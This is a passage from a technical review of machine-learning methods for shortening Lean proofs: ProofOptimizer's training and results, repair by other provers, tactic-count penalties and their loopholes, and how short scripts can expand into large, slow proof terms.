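The first training method is expert iteration. In each round, the model generates four rewrites of every proof, and Lean checks them. The shortest valid rewrite becomes a training example if it is at least 20% shorter than its input. Without that threshold, much of the training data could consist of rewrites that drop only a token or two. The shortened proofs then serve as inputs for the next round. From the second round on, the training data also pairs the newest version of each proof with the original, so the model trains on larger reductions in length than it could make in one step.

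The second method is reinforcement learning with the reward above, in groups of eight attempts, starting from the model produced by two rounds of expert iteration.

### How much shorter the proofs became

The main tests used Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs of 194 problems from miniF2F and 75 from PutnamBench. When the prover had several valid proofs of a problem, Gu and colleagues took the shortest, so the starting proofs were already shorter than its typical output.

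Before the model sees a proof, a linter (a program that looks for flaws in code) removes every tactic that leaves the proof state unchanged, which cuts the average length by less than a tenth. Most of the excess therefore lies in tactics that change the proof state, such as those that prove a claim the argument doesn't need or spell out steps that an automation tactic could handle.

The model then shortens the proof over several rounds. In each round, it generates many rewrites, and the shortest valid one becomes the input for the next round. The table gives average proof lengths in tokens.

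| Stage | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 334 | 1,468 |
| After the linter | 302 | 1,359 |
| Round 1 (64 attempts) | 144 | 1,123 |
| Round 6 (64 attempts) | 104 | 969 |
| Round 7 (1,024 attempts) | 88 | 890 |
| Round 8 (1,024 attempts) | 75 | 811 |

Gu and colleagues summarize these results as average reductions of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. They averaged the percentage saved on each proof, so a short proof counts as much as a long one. Total text fell by less, about 78% on miniF2F and 45% on PutnamBench, because short proofs shrank proportionally more.

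On miniF2F, most of the improvement comes in the first round, and rounds 2 to 6 bring small gains. The improvement in rounds 7 and 8 may come from more attempts, a higher sampling temperature, or both. Gu and colleagues increased the number of attempts and raised the temperature, which makes the model's output more varied, from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.5.

Many of the miniF2F proofs shrink to a single step, usually one call to an automation tactic such as `linarith`. Much of the reported reduction therefore comes from moving work from the script into Lean's automation, where it doesn't add to the token count. Most of the shortened proofs still check faster than the originals, though a few check far more slowly.

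Long proofs are harder to shorten because the model has more chances to break them. For Seed-Prover's four IMO 2025 proofs, Gu and colleagues got around this by shortening each lemma separately and putting the results back together.

| IMO 2025 problem | Theorems in the proof | Original tokens | Shortened tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| 3 | 52 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
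| 4 | 88 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 14 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

This division produces pieces that average between about 300 and 620 tokens, much closer to the training data than a 36,000-token proof. The method took a lot of computing time, roughly 3,000 hours on H100 graphics processors for each problem. It also could not change the overall argument, because it could rewrite each lemma's proof but not its statement. A person might shorten the first proof more by noticing that some of its 80 theorems are unnecessary.

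### Better single attempts, less variety

Reinforcement learning greatly improved ProofOptimizer's typical rewrite but had little effect on its best one. The table shows the average percentage reduction in length relative to the linted proofs, counting an invalid rewrite as no reduction.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
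|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for shortening | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5 | 73.4 | 23.8 | 24.2 |

Gu and colleagues estimate the best-of-32 figures from a larger number of samples, so that they don't depend on one lucky draw. If $n$ attempts save $x_1\le\dots\le x_n$, the estimate for the best of $k$ is

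$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,x_i ,$$

which weights each attempt by the chance that it would be the best in a random subset of $k$.

Reinforcement learning can improve the average result of one attempt while worsening the best of 32. Suppose a model has two ways to rewrite a proof. The safe way always saves 50%, and the bold way saves 90% but is valid only one time in ten. If the model chooses between them with equal probability, one attempt saves about 30% on average. The best of 32 saves about 82%, because at least one bold rewrite will probably succeed. Reinforcement learning rewards the average attempt, and the bold way averages only 9%, so training pushes the model towards the safe way alone. Both one attempt and the best of 32 then save 50%.

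Expert iteration probably preserves more variety because it trains on the best of four attempts, so a single successful bold rewrite keeps three safe ones out of the training data.

The apparent drop from 72.3% to 70.9% on miniF2F, though, comes from comparing the model trained by reinforcement learning with one that had a third round of expert iteration. Reinforcement learning started after only two rounds, when the model's best of 32 solved 70.6%, so it raised the score slightly, but by less than a third round would have. On PutnamBench the score did fall, from 24.7% to 21.1%. Proofs in that benchmark are about four times as long as those in the training data, which may be why the model needs variety more there.

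The length reward may not have caused the loss of variety. Gu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning commonly reduces variety, and they did not test a different reward for comparison. Shortening in rounds depends on finding one very good rewrite among many, so they used the expert-iteration model for it. A prover also needs varied attempts on hard theorems, where one unusual attempt in a hundred may be the only one that works.

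### Why repaired proofs grow

With 64 attempts per proof, 63% of ProofOptimizer's rewrites were valid on miniF2F and 27% on PutnamBench. Gu and colleagues gave the invalid rewrites, along with Lean's error messages, to Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair. It fixed 62% of them on miniF2F and 17% on PutnamBench, but most of the repaired PutnamBench proofs were longer than the originals. Even after another pass of the linter, fewer than 5% of the miniF2F repairs and 2% of the PutnamBench repairs were shorter than ProofOptimizer's best rewrite.

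One failed rewrite, for a problem about remainders, consisted of four short lines ending in a call to `omega`. The repaired version had 93 tokens. It restored much of the 126-token original, including its split into cases, and added two tactics to try if the first ones failed. The prover's instructions didn't include the original, but the prover had written it and repeated the same patterns. The instructions called for a proof plan and an analysis of the errors, but not for a short proof.

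Sampling more rewrites worked better than repairing failed ones. On miniF2F, 64 rewrites followed by repair and linting reduced the average length to 132 tokens, compared with 130 for 128 rewrites and 125 for two rounds of 64. The differences are small, but repair is also slower because the model that does it, Goedel-Prover-V2, is larger and writes long reasoning before each answer. Provers such as Seed-Prover revise their drafts until Lean accepts them, and the same tendency to fix errors by adding steps may explain some of the length of their proofs.

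### Shorter proofs as training data

Training on shorter proofs might improve a prover even without a length penalty in its reward. Gu and colleagues tested this with two training sets that covered the same problems. One contained Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and the other contained ProofOptimizer's shortened versions, which averaged 85. They trained the same base model on each set and measured how many miniF2F problems it solved within 32 attempts. Training on the shorter proofs gave about 2% better accuracy.

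This is weak evidence for a general rule. miniF2F has 244 test problems, so the difference is at most five problems. The comparison covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one source of proofs, and Gu and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance. They call the experiment preliminary.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Training on the original proofs produced occasional jumps in the training loss, probably from batches with extremely long proofs. A lower learning rate reduced the jumps but didn't improve accuracy, so they don't seem to explain the gap. The shortened proofs also rely more on automation, and a model that learns to try `nlinarith` or `omega` early will solve some competition problems for that reason alone. Separating the effect of shorter proofs from that of more automation would require also training on proofs shortened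 without adding automation.

The result does agree in direction with the much larger gains Lample and colleagues found when they trained on minimal proofs in Metamath. More recent work hasn't settled the question for Lean. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained another 7-billion-parameter model to improve existing proofs, but they left the effect of improved training data on provers to future work.

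### Other shorteners, and proofs by people

Shortening proofs may not require special training. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, used a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, without changing its weights. They gave it a bank of 9,237 rewriting strategies that another model had extracted from more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs, and trained a separate search model to pick the strategies that fit a given passage. Gemini plans a series of changes and makes them one at a time. If Lean rejects a change, Gemini gets a limited number of tries to fix it, and the fix must keep to the planned simplification. The system adopts a new version only if it is shorter. This avoids the problem Gu and colleagues had with repairs.

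On the same proofs, and counting tokens the same way, Lean Refactor shortened proofs by 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench, compared with 87.9% and 57.2% for ProofOptimizer. Lean Refactor made 30 calls per theorem to a large commercial model, while ProofOptimizer drew 2,432 samples from a small one. Lu and colleagues couldn't run the two under equal conditions because ProofOptimizer's weights are not public.

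In their tests of individual parts, the same model saved 37.0% on PutnamBench without the planner or the strategies. Adding the planner raised this to 62.0%, and adding the strategies raised it to 70.4%. Most of the gain on long proofs therefore comes from planning the changes before making them.

Proofs written by people can be shortened less. Lean Refactor shortened proofs from four Lean research projects by between 20% and 34%. Ahuja and colleagues, who count tactics instead of tokens, report an average saving of 0.33 tactics per theorem on research-level proofs, taking the best of 16 attempts. The average ranges from 1.28 tactics in HepLean, a physics library, to 0.016 in Mathlib, whose proofs Ahuja and colleagues suggest are often concise already. The reduction of nearly nine tenths on miniF2F therefore comes mostly from removing unnecessary text that an earlier model wrote.

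Models occasionally wrote shorter proofs than humans had, even before anyone trained them to shorten proofs. According to Gu and colleagues, GPT-f, a prover that Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI described in 2020, found 23 proofs shorter than the versions in the Metamath library.

Some newer work aims at more than length. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) uses a coding agent to break generated Lean proofs into modular pieces, with a tool that extracts a fragment of a proof as a standalone theorem. Gu and colleagues excluded this kind of structural change by keeping every lemma statement fixed. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes an agent for Lean Refactor Arena, a set of 60 tasks in which each proof must work in specified versions of Lean. The agent keeps the best verified proof so far, and a conventional program then tries a fixed list of simplifications on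 it.

### Penalizing length from the start

No published experiment seems to penalize a Lean or Isabelle prover for the number of tokens in its written proofs while it learns to prove. Companies that keep their training methods private may have tried it. The closest published designs penalize the number of steps. AlphaProof, the main example, applies a penalty of −1 per step, and *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) does the same for Tamarin, a tool for analyzing security protocols. The 2026 design also penalizes steps that take long to run and steps that increase the number of possible next moves.

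Pruning is a gentler alternative. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a Lean prover that removes redundant tactics from the proofs it has found. It deletes a tactic, checks that the rest still proves the theorem, and then starts again from the beginning, because one deletion can make another possible. In a representative run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. A model that trains on pruned proofs can learn to leave out useless steps. Because pruning happens only after a proof has succeeded, it gives the model no reason to prefer a riskier method. However, pruning can't replace a roundabout argument with a better one.

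It is also uncertain how much training lengthens proofs when the reward doesn't penalize length. Gu and colleagues attribute long proofs to training for correctness alone, but Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable under all the rewards they compared, none of which penalized length. They used a 7-billion-parameter model on fairly short proofs, so the finding may not hold for systems that write thousands of lines.

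Proofs can also get shorter because a prover gets better at searching. *Reap* (2026) trains a small model to guide proof search, using successive rounds of reinforcement learning. On 151 problems that all the compared versions solved, proofs had an average of 10.4 fewer top-level actions after four rounds than before training. The search trees also shrank by about 2,200 nodes on average, which suggests that the trained model finds a working continuation sooner. After another round, 81 of 191 shared proofs were shorter, 78 were the same length and 32 were longer. The median proof had two actions by then, so nearly all the further shortening came from a minority of long proofs.

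## Penalties on the number of tactic calls

A penalty on tactic calls favors different proofs depending on how developers count tactics and how much work one tactic can do. AlphaProof has such a penalty, but the most direct test is in an appendix by Ji and colleagues, who trained the same prover with and without a tactic-count term.

### What counts as one tactic

An example in that appendix shows that a three-line proof can have two different tactic counts. The proof consists of `intro x`, `rw [h]` and `ring`, but Lean's output for it lists four tactics. From its position in the file, the extra entry appears to be the `h` inside the brackets of `rw [h]`. It records the same change of goal as the entry for the whole `rw`, so a tactic count taken from this output includes the same rewrite twice.

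Lean keeps a separate proof state for each lemma in a rewrite so that an editor can show the goal after each one. It doesn't do this for the lemmas given to `simp`. A `rw` with three lemmas would therefore count as four tactics, and a `simp` with the same three lemmas as one. A penalty based on this count would favor `simp` for a reason unrelated to the argument. Ji and colleagues don't explain whether their counting function removes such duplicates.

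The table compares three simpler ways of counting.

| Script | Top-level commands | Tactic names in the text | Tactic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `intro x`, `rw [h]`, `ring` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One `rw` with three lemmas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `have : m ≤ 71 := by nlinarith` | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `interval_cases m <;> interval_cases n <;> simp_all` | 1 | 3 | up to 5,113 |

The second row is Mathlib's own proof of `mul_div_assoc`. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) uses it to illustrate a tally of tactic names over 79,910 proofs. The proof performs three rewriting steps in one tactic call.

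The last row comes from one of Gu and colleagues' shortened proofs, about positive integers $m$ and $n$ that are each at most 71. `interval_cases m` splits the goal into 71 cases, one for each value of $m$. The symbol `<;>` runs the next tactic on every goal that the previous one leaves, so `interval_cases n` runs 71 times and `simp_all` up to 5,041 times.

If developers count only top-level commands, a model can put almost any amount of work in a nested block without raising the count. Some of the Goedel-Prover-V2 proofs that Gu and colleagues print already have this structure. They restate the theorem as `h_main`, prove it in an indented block and finish with `exact h_main`, which makes two top-level commands however long the block is. Counting tactic names would include the tactics inside the block, but it still favors long argument lists and powerful tactics. Counting each time a tactic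 runs would heavily penalize the enumeration in the last row, but developers would need a record of the execution as well as the script.

A model could also define its own tactics, since Lean and Rocq both let a user name a sequence of tactics and call it as one. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) describes TacMiner, a tool that finds recurring sequences in existing proofs, turns them into custom tactics and rewrites the proofs to call them. With these tactics, a prover based on a language model solved 60% of a set of 50 theorems, up from 22%. The set contained only theorems whose rewritten proofs used at least one of the new tactics, so the gain on ordinary theorems is probably smaller. Custom tactics can be useful, but each one turns several counted steps into one. A per-call penalty would therefore reward a model for defining them even when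 they had no other benefit, unless the developers also penalized the definitions.

The opposite approach is to make every tactic small. *Nazrin* (2026) describes a Lean prover that uses "atomic" tactics, because Lean otherwise allows an unbounded range of tactics for proving the same thing. If each tactic can do only a little, the tactic count is a fairer measure of the work in a proof. But routine arithmetic, which a person would leave to `ring`, then takes many steps.

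### What the automation tactics do

A plain tactic such as `apply` uses one lemma that the author chose. An automation tactic makes such choices itself, sometimes thousands of them.

| Tactic | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `simp_all` | Lean | Rewrites the goal and all hypotheses with a database of simplification lemmas, using each hypothesis to simplify the others, until nothing changes |
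| `nlinarith` | Lean | Multiplies pairs of known inequalities, then looks for a linear combination of the results that proves the goal |
| `omega` | Lean | Proves statements in linear arithmetic over whole numbers, including division and remainders by fixed numbers |
| `grind` | Lean | Groups terms known to be equal, applies library lemmas that match them, splits into cases and calls arithmetic solvers |
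| `decide` | Lean | Runs a program that computes whether the statement is true |
| `auto` | Isabelle | Simplifies all open goals and applies rules of logic to them, possibly leaving some unfinished |
| `blast` | Isabelle | Searches for a proof using rules of logic and set theory |
| `metis` | Isabelle | Searches for a proof in first-order logic from a list of named facts |
| `smt` | Isabelle | Sends the goal to an external solver and replays the solver's proof |

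A small change to one call can greatly change the amount of work. `nlinarith` multiplies every pair of facts, including each fact with itself, so $k$ hints add $k(k+1)/2$ products. The 18 hints in the original proof of the 1983 IMO inequality give 171 products, and the 6 in ProofOptimizer's version give 21.

Isabelle's Sledgehammer selects facts from the library that might help with a goal, often several hundred of them, and sends them with the goal to external automatic provers. If one of the provers succeeds, Sledgehammer suggests a short call, typically `metis` with the few facts that the external proof used. The user pastes that call into the script, which contains no other record of the search, so a tactic count includes the whole process as one call.

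*TacticToe* (2018) reports figures for a similar procedure in HOL4, a proof assistant related to Isabelle. The external prover E, given 128 facts for each goal, proved 34.5% of the test theorems. In 95% of those cases, a single call to HOL4's Metis tactic rebuilt the proof within two seconds from the facts E had used. The TacticToe prover, which learned from human proofs how to search with ordinary tactics, proved 66.4%. One Metis call was therefore enough for about a third of the theorems, but the prover needed other tactics to prove more.

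Learned Isabelle provers have used Sledgehammer in two main ways. In Thor, a system from 2022, a language model learns when to hand a goal to Sledgehammer instead of writing the next step itself. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, from about the same time, the model writes an outline of intermediate claims, and Sledgehammer and a few standard tactics fill in the missing proofs. A penalty per tactic call would encourage a model like Thor's to call Sledgehammer as early as possible, but it would discourage the outlines, because each intermediate claim adds at least two steps, one to state it and one to prove it.

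The same is true in Lean, where `have` states an intermediate claim and counts as a tactic. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per call, replacing $k$ steps with one automation call reduces the total penalty by $(k-1)\lambda$, however long the call runs. The reduction is largest for the longest explicit arguments, which are often the ones whose steps a reader would most like to see.

### A direct test of a tactic-count reward

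While training a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover, Ji and colleagues tried three additions to the reward for accepted proofs. The first was the number of tactics. The second rewarded automation by averaging the "power" values that a dictionary assigns to the proof's tactics. The third rewarded tactics that reduce the number of open goals. Each addition had its own training run, with a weight of 1.0. The table shows how many of miniF2F's 244 test problems the resulting models solved within 32 attempts, calculated from the percentages.

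| Reward in training | Solved | Problems (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.1% | 154 |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% | 167 |
| With the tactic count | 69.2% | 169 |
| With average automation power | 68.0% | 166 |
| With goal reduction | 67.2% | 164 |

The tactic-count run scored 0.8 points higher, a difference of about two problems. Ji and colleagues call this a slight gain, and it could easily be chance. For other provers tested with 32 samples, they list standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points. If their prover varies as much, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of around 0.85 points, not counting variation between training runs. Letting the model trained without the count revise failed proofs up to three times, instead of once, also raised its score to 69.2%.

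It is also unclear which behavior the count rewarded. Ji and colleagues explain that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but the formula they print adds the count to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + \lambda_{tc}\,\mathrm{Count}(p).$$

With a weight of 1.0, a valid proof would earn an extra point for every tactic. Subtracting the count instead would cause a different problem. The table shows both versions for a group of two valid proofs and two failures, assuming that success earns 1 and failure 0. As in their training, the advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

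| Attempt | Reward, count added | Advantage | Reward, count subtracted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 5 tactics | 6 | −0.19 | −4 | +0.30 |
| Valid, 25 tactics | 26 | +1.69 | −24 | −1.71 |
| Each failure | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.70 |

As printed, the formula makes the short valid proof less likely and the long one more likely. If the sign is reversed, a failed attempt earns more than any proof with at least two tactics, and a model trained that way would be unlikely to have solved more problems. The code may have subtracted a count scaled to a small range, in which case the experiment tested a penalty. It may also have followed the printed formula, in which case a model rewarded for writing more tactics solved the two extra problems.

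The appendix reports only the success rates, not the lengths of the resulting proofs, so it doesn't show whether the tactic-count model wrote shorter proofs or used more automation than the others. A score over 32 attempts could also hide a drop in single-attempt success.

The other two additions have weaknesses of their own. Because the automation reward is an average, a model can raise it by dropping a simple step, but also by adding powerful tactics that the proof doesn't need. The goal-reduction reward gives each tactic

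$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right),$$

where $g$ is the number of open goals. In the three-tactic example, `intro` and `rw` both leave one goal and earn 0, while `ring` closes it and earns 1. A helpful rewrite is worth nothing, and the tactic that finishes gets all the credit.

The appendix doesn't specify how the scores of several tactics combine. If the training code averaged them, a proof by a single automation call would earn the maximum of 1, and the three-tactic proof would earn a third of that. If it added them, the model could earn a higher score by splitting goals. Closing one goal directly earns 1, but splitting it in two and closing the halves in turn earns 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

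Ji and colleagues kept the plain success reward for their main model. The experiment suggests that a tactic-count term doesn't necessarily ruin a prover, but it is too small and too poorly specified to support a stronger conclusion.

### The case for one call to `omega`

The best argument for rewarding fewer tactic calls is that provers sometimes write long proofs of statements that one tactic can prove faster. Gu and colleagues give an example from miniF2F, `mathd_numbertheory_765`, which states that if $x$ is a negative integer and $24x$ leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1199, then $x \le -449$.

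Goedel-Prover-V2's proof has about twenty tactics. It assumes that $x$ is at least −448, restates several hypotheses, and then uses `interval_cases` to check every value from −448 to −1. The proof took 2.5 seconds. ProofOptimizer replaced it with the single tactic `omega`, which took 0.5 seconds. Goedel-Prover-V2 had not found this shorter proof in 64 samples.

The replacement loses little explanation, because the longer proof didn't explain the result either. A person might reason that the condition means $24x = 1199q + 15$ for some integer $q$. Since 1199 is one less than $24 \times 50$, the right-hand side is divisible by 24 only if $q$ is 15 more than a multiple of 24. The largest negative $q$ of that kind is −9, which gives $x = -449$. Neither Lean proof contains this argument. When the alternative is checking 448 cases, a penalty on tactic calls favors the better proof.

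A penalty might not have led the prover to that proof, since training can only reinforce proofs that the model writes. If the model tried `omega` alone in 1% of its attempts, a group of 32 attempts would have only a 28% chance of containing at least one such proof. A penalty could still shorten the long proof gradually, for instance by discouraging restated hypotheses. A rewriting model can more easily go straight to the short proof, because it sees the finished proof and can try to replace all of it.

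The cost is greater when the original proof does contain an argument, as the solution of the three linear equations did, because a reader then loses its intermediate results. Intermediate claims also help when a proof fails. If a script states ten facts and the sixth no longer follows, Lean reports the error at the sixth, whereas a failed call to `nlinarith` gives few clues about what is missing. (Automation can also stop working after a library update, and a short call can build a very large proof term.)

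Kim and Yun describe a 1960 IMO problem that their model solved only after it learned to write more explicit steps. The prover had to show that $x < 45/8$. The starting model called `nlinarith` straight away and failed. After training with a separate score for each tactic, the model proved some intermediate facts first and then called `nlinarith` successfully. Kim and Yun present this single problem as an anecdote, but a penalty per tactic would have lowered the reward for each intermediate fact. If the `nlinarith` call succeeded even occasionally without those facts, a large enough penalty would favor leaving them out.

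### How often provers call automation

Counts of each tactic before and after training would show whether a reward pushes provers towards automation, but such counts are hard to find. The closest comparison is in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which examined the shape of proofs in which a tactic such as `constructor` splits a goal in two. In the data that Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from before reinforcement learning, 51% of these proofs were balanced, 14% had most of the work in the first part and 35% in the second. After reinforcement learning, the model favored balanced proofs and avoided those with most of the work in the second part.

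*BFS-Prover* (2025) reports tactic counts over time for a Lean prover trained by expert iteration. The prover's proofs averaged 10.2 tactics in an earlier round and 16.7 in a later one, an increase the paper attributes to the prover becoming able to solve harder theorems. Because a rising count can be a sign of progress, developers who want to know whether a penalty has shortened proofs need to compare proofs of the same theorems before and after adding it.

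In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) counted the first tactics in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL's attempts to prove miniF2F problems. Of about 13,000 attempts, 37.2% began with `have`, 14.1% with `rw` and 14.0% with `norm_num`, an automation tactic for numerical calculations. For nearly half the problems, every attempt began with the same tactic. A prover that varies its first tactic so little would seldom find a proof that uses `omega` alone, however large the reward for one.

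Burton then forced the prover to begin with particular tactics, half of them automation tactics such as `simp` and `nlinarith`. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 55 problems instead of 38. Burton checked 24 newly solved problems. In only 3 of them did an automation tactic finish the proof with almost nothing after it, and the other 21 needed further tactics from the model.

These figures should be treated with caution, because Burton's set-up seems to have handicapped the prover. It solved 17.2% of the problems with 32 ordinary attempts, while Ji and colleagues list 50.0% for the same model and number of attempts. In Burton's tests, the version without reinforcement learning solved nothing, so there were no earlier proofs to compare. Ji and colleagues list 29.7% for that version with 128 attempts, so it seems possible to count this model's tactic calls before and after reinforcement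 learning.

More counts are available from finished AI-written proofs, but they don't isolate the effect of training. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that 21% of the proofs in a collection from OpenAI call automation, compared with 4% of Mathlib's, and that the two use rewriting about equally. The two collections cover different mathematics, which may explain some of the gap.

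*Lean Census* (2026) compares whole libraries and finds 6.8 to 15.8 tactic steps per declaration in those written by AI, and 4.6 to 8.5 in those written by people. The two groups differ more clearly in how often they state new intermediate facts, with 12 to 21 per hundred tactic steps in the AI-written libraries and 6 to 8 in the human-written ones. A penalty on tactics would probably bring AI-written proofs closer to human ones on both measures, but it would do so by removing stated facts, and it would not reward the model for keeping the ones that matter to a reader.

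*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) shows that written instructions can strongly affect which tactics a language model uses. The model formalized a topology textbook under rules that prohibited unrestricted automation and required a name for each intermediate result. The result contains more than 16,000 `have` steps, with 8,879 calls to `blast` and 4,608 to `simp`, but only 576 to `auto` and 100 to `metis`. The paper calls this style verbose but debuggable. Nobody trained the model with a penalty for this project, so these numbers reflect the instructions and the model's existing habits. A flat penalty per tactic call would discourage the intermediate steps that the rules encouraged, and it would not help enforce the restriction on automation.

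### Alternatives to a flat charge

One option is to penalize only the steps that achieve nothing. *TacticZero* (2021), a prover for HOL4 that learned without human proofs, received −0.1 when a tactic left its open goals unchanged. It received 5 for a completed proof, or 15 if the theorem was one it rarely managed to prove, and −5 for a failed attempt. Fifty wasted steps therefore canceled out the reward for an ordinary proof. This design discourages repetition without favoring automation, since any step that changes the goals avoids the penalty, however small the step is. It doesn't discourage detours, because a step can change the goals without bringing the proof closer to completion.

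Kim and Yun's tactic-level scores also avoid favoring automation. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. Each score affects only the first token of its tactic, usually the tactic's name, so the scores create no incentive to add or remove steps. With 64 attempts per problem, training with these scores raised one prover's success rate on miniF2F by 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for training on success alone. On a second benchmark, ProofNet, the scores gave the same prover no improvement over training on success alone.

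A third option is to give each tactic its own penalty, such as $\lambda$ for a plain step and $w\lambda$ for an automation call. Replacing $k$ plain steps with one call then reduces the total penalty by $(k-w)\lambda$, so a call increases the reward only if it replaces more than $w$ steps. Under the flat penalty, $w = 1$, replacing two steps is enough. If $w = 10$, writing out nine steps of routine arithmetic is penalized less than calling `ring`, though few readers would prefer the longer proof. A moderate weight might keep short arguments visible and still allow `omega` to replace a check of 448 cases.

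Ji and colleagues' dictionary of tactic power could supply such weights, but they used it to reward powerful tactics and didn't report a run that penalized them. Any fixed list would also give every call to a tactic the same weight, whether `nlinarith` has 6 hints or 18. Similar tactics can also differ in speed. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* reports that `meson`, another proof-search tactic, is typically ten times as fast as `metis` in general topology, though the model used `metis` more often. A custom tactic would have no weight until someone added it to the list.

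Measuring the work of each call as it runs would solve these problems. The total would then be close to the checking time of the whole proof, and the number of tactics would no longer matter.

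## Short proofs that expand into large proof terms

A short script can be slow to check because the kernel checks the proof term that Lean builds from it, which can be far larger. The cost of a proof therefore depends on the size of the script, the size of the term and the amount of computation the kernel does when it evaluates expressions inside the term. A tactic can shrink one of these and enlarge another, and a penalty on written length covers only the script. (Lean may also search for a long time before it finds a proof, and that search can leave no trace in either the script or the term.)

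### Short tactics with different costs

`linarith` produces a compact certificate. In the problem with three linear equations, ProofOptimizer's script used it to show that $a=-4$. Four times the first equation minus the other two gives $10a=-40$, so the multipliers 4, −1 and −1 are enough to confirm the result. `linarith` treats each equation as two inequalities and searches for each one's multiplier, but the proof term contains only the multipliers and a proof that the other variables cancel.

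`nlinarith` produces the same kind of certificate after a larger search. Gu and colleagues report that, on the 1983 IMO inequality, the proof with 18 hints took 5.57 seconds and the one with 6 hints took 1.20 seconds. The proof term doesn't need to include products that turned out to be useless, so the two terms may be similar in size, and most of the time saved probably came from the search.

`interval_cases` splits a goal into many cases, and the proof term has to contain a proof of each, but the script stays the same length however many cases there are. If two variables could each be as large as 710 instead of 71, two nested splits would produce 504,100 cases instead of 5,041.

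`decide` proves a statement by evaluation. It works on statements for which Lean has a procedure that returns true or false, such as a claim about every number below 1,000. The term is roughly this:

```lean
of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)
```

The part `Eq.refl true` is a proof that true equals true. To accept it as a proof that the procedure's result equals true, the kernel must run the procedure. The term is equally small however many steps the run takes. Ordinary `decide` evaluates the procedure twice, once during elaboration and once in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes an option, `decide +kernel`, that skips the first evaluation.

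| Tactic | Script | Proof term | Kernel's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `linarith` | One token, plus any hints | Multipliers and a check that they work | Little |
| `interval_cases` | A few tokens | A proof for every case | Grows with the number of cases |
| `decide` | One token | Tiny | The whole calculation |

### Two proofs that became shorter and slower

ProofOptimizer shortened 75 PutnamBench proofs, and 50 of them ran more than 10% faster as a result. But several became much slower, and Gu and colleagues include two of these in the paper.

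The problem `aime_1984_p1` concerns a sequence in which each term is 1 more than the one before. The terms $u_1$ to $u_{98}$ add up to 137, and the task is to show that the even-numbered terms add up to 93. The original proof has about 80 lines and takes 0.91 seconds. ProofOptimizer's version has five tokens and takes 10.84 seconds:

```lean
simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ]
linarith
```

The original proof first proves the formula $u_n=u_0+n$, then substitutes it into both sums, which become $98u_0+4851$ and $49u_0+2450$. Since the first sum equals 137, $49u_0$ is −2357 and the second sum is 93.

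The short version has no formula for $u_n$. `simp_all` repeatedly applies the lemma `Finset.sum_range_succ`, which splits the last term off a sum, until it has written out all 98 terms of one sum and all 49 of the other. It can then relate the terms only through the rule that each is 1 more than the one before. Reducing every term separately to $u_0$ would take 4,851 steps for the first sum and 2,450 for the second, the same index sums that the original proof computes. The real number of steps is probably lower, because the simplifier caches results for expressions it has already handled. Gu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the large proof terms that these tactics produce, but they give only total times, so it is unclear how much of the extra ten seconds Lean spent building the term and how much the kernel spent checking it.

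The problem `mathd_numbertheory_711` asks for a proof that $m+n$ is at least 72 when $m$ and $n$ are positive integers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112. The original proof and its shortened version both use $mn=8\times112=896$. Both assume that $m+n$ is below 72, conclude that neither number exceeds 71, and derive a contradiction in each case. The original takes 4.87 seconds to check, and the shortened version takes 74.63 seconds.

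The difference comes from a step that ProofOptimizer deleted. After splitting on $m$, the original runs `try omega`, which closes any goal that `omega` can prove and leaves the others unchanged. Once $m$ is fixed, $mn=896$ is a linear equation in $n$. For $m=5$ it has no whole-number solution, and for $m=16$ it gives $n=56$, so the sum is 72, which contradicts the assumption. Only $m=28$ and $m=32$ remain, because $28 \cdot 32 = 896$ and $28 + 32 = 60$. To exclude them, the proof has to use their greatest common divisor, which is 4, not 8.

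`omega` therefore closes 69 of the 71 goals, and the original proof splits on $n$ only in the remaining two, which leaves at most 142 pairs to check. The shortened proof checks up to 5,041 pairs, at about 15 milliseconds each. `(try omega) <;>` is five tokens long by ProofOptimizer's count. Putting those tokens back into the short proof would probably restore most of the speed, but a reward based only on length is higher without them.

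### What lemmas and computation save

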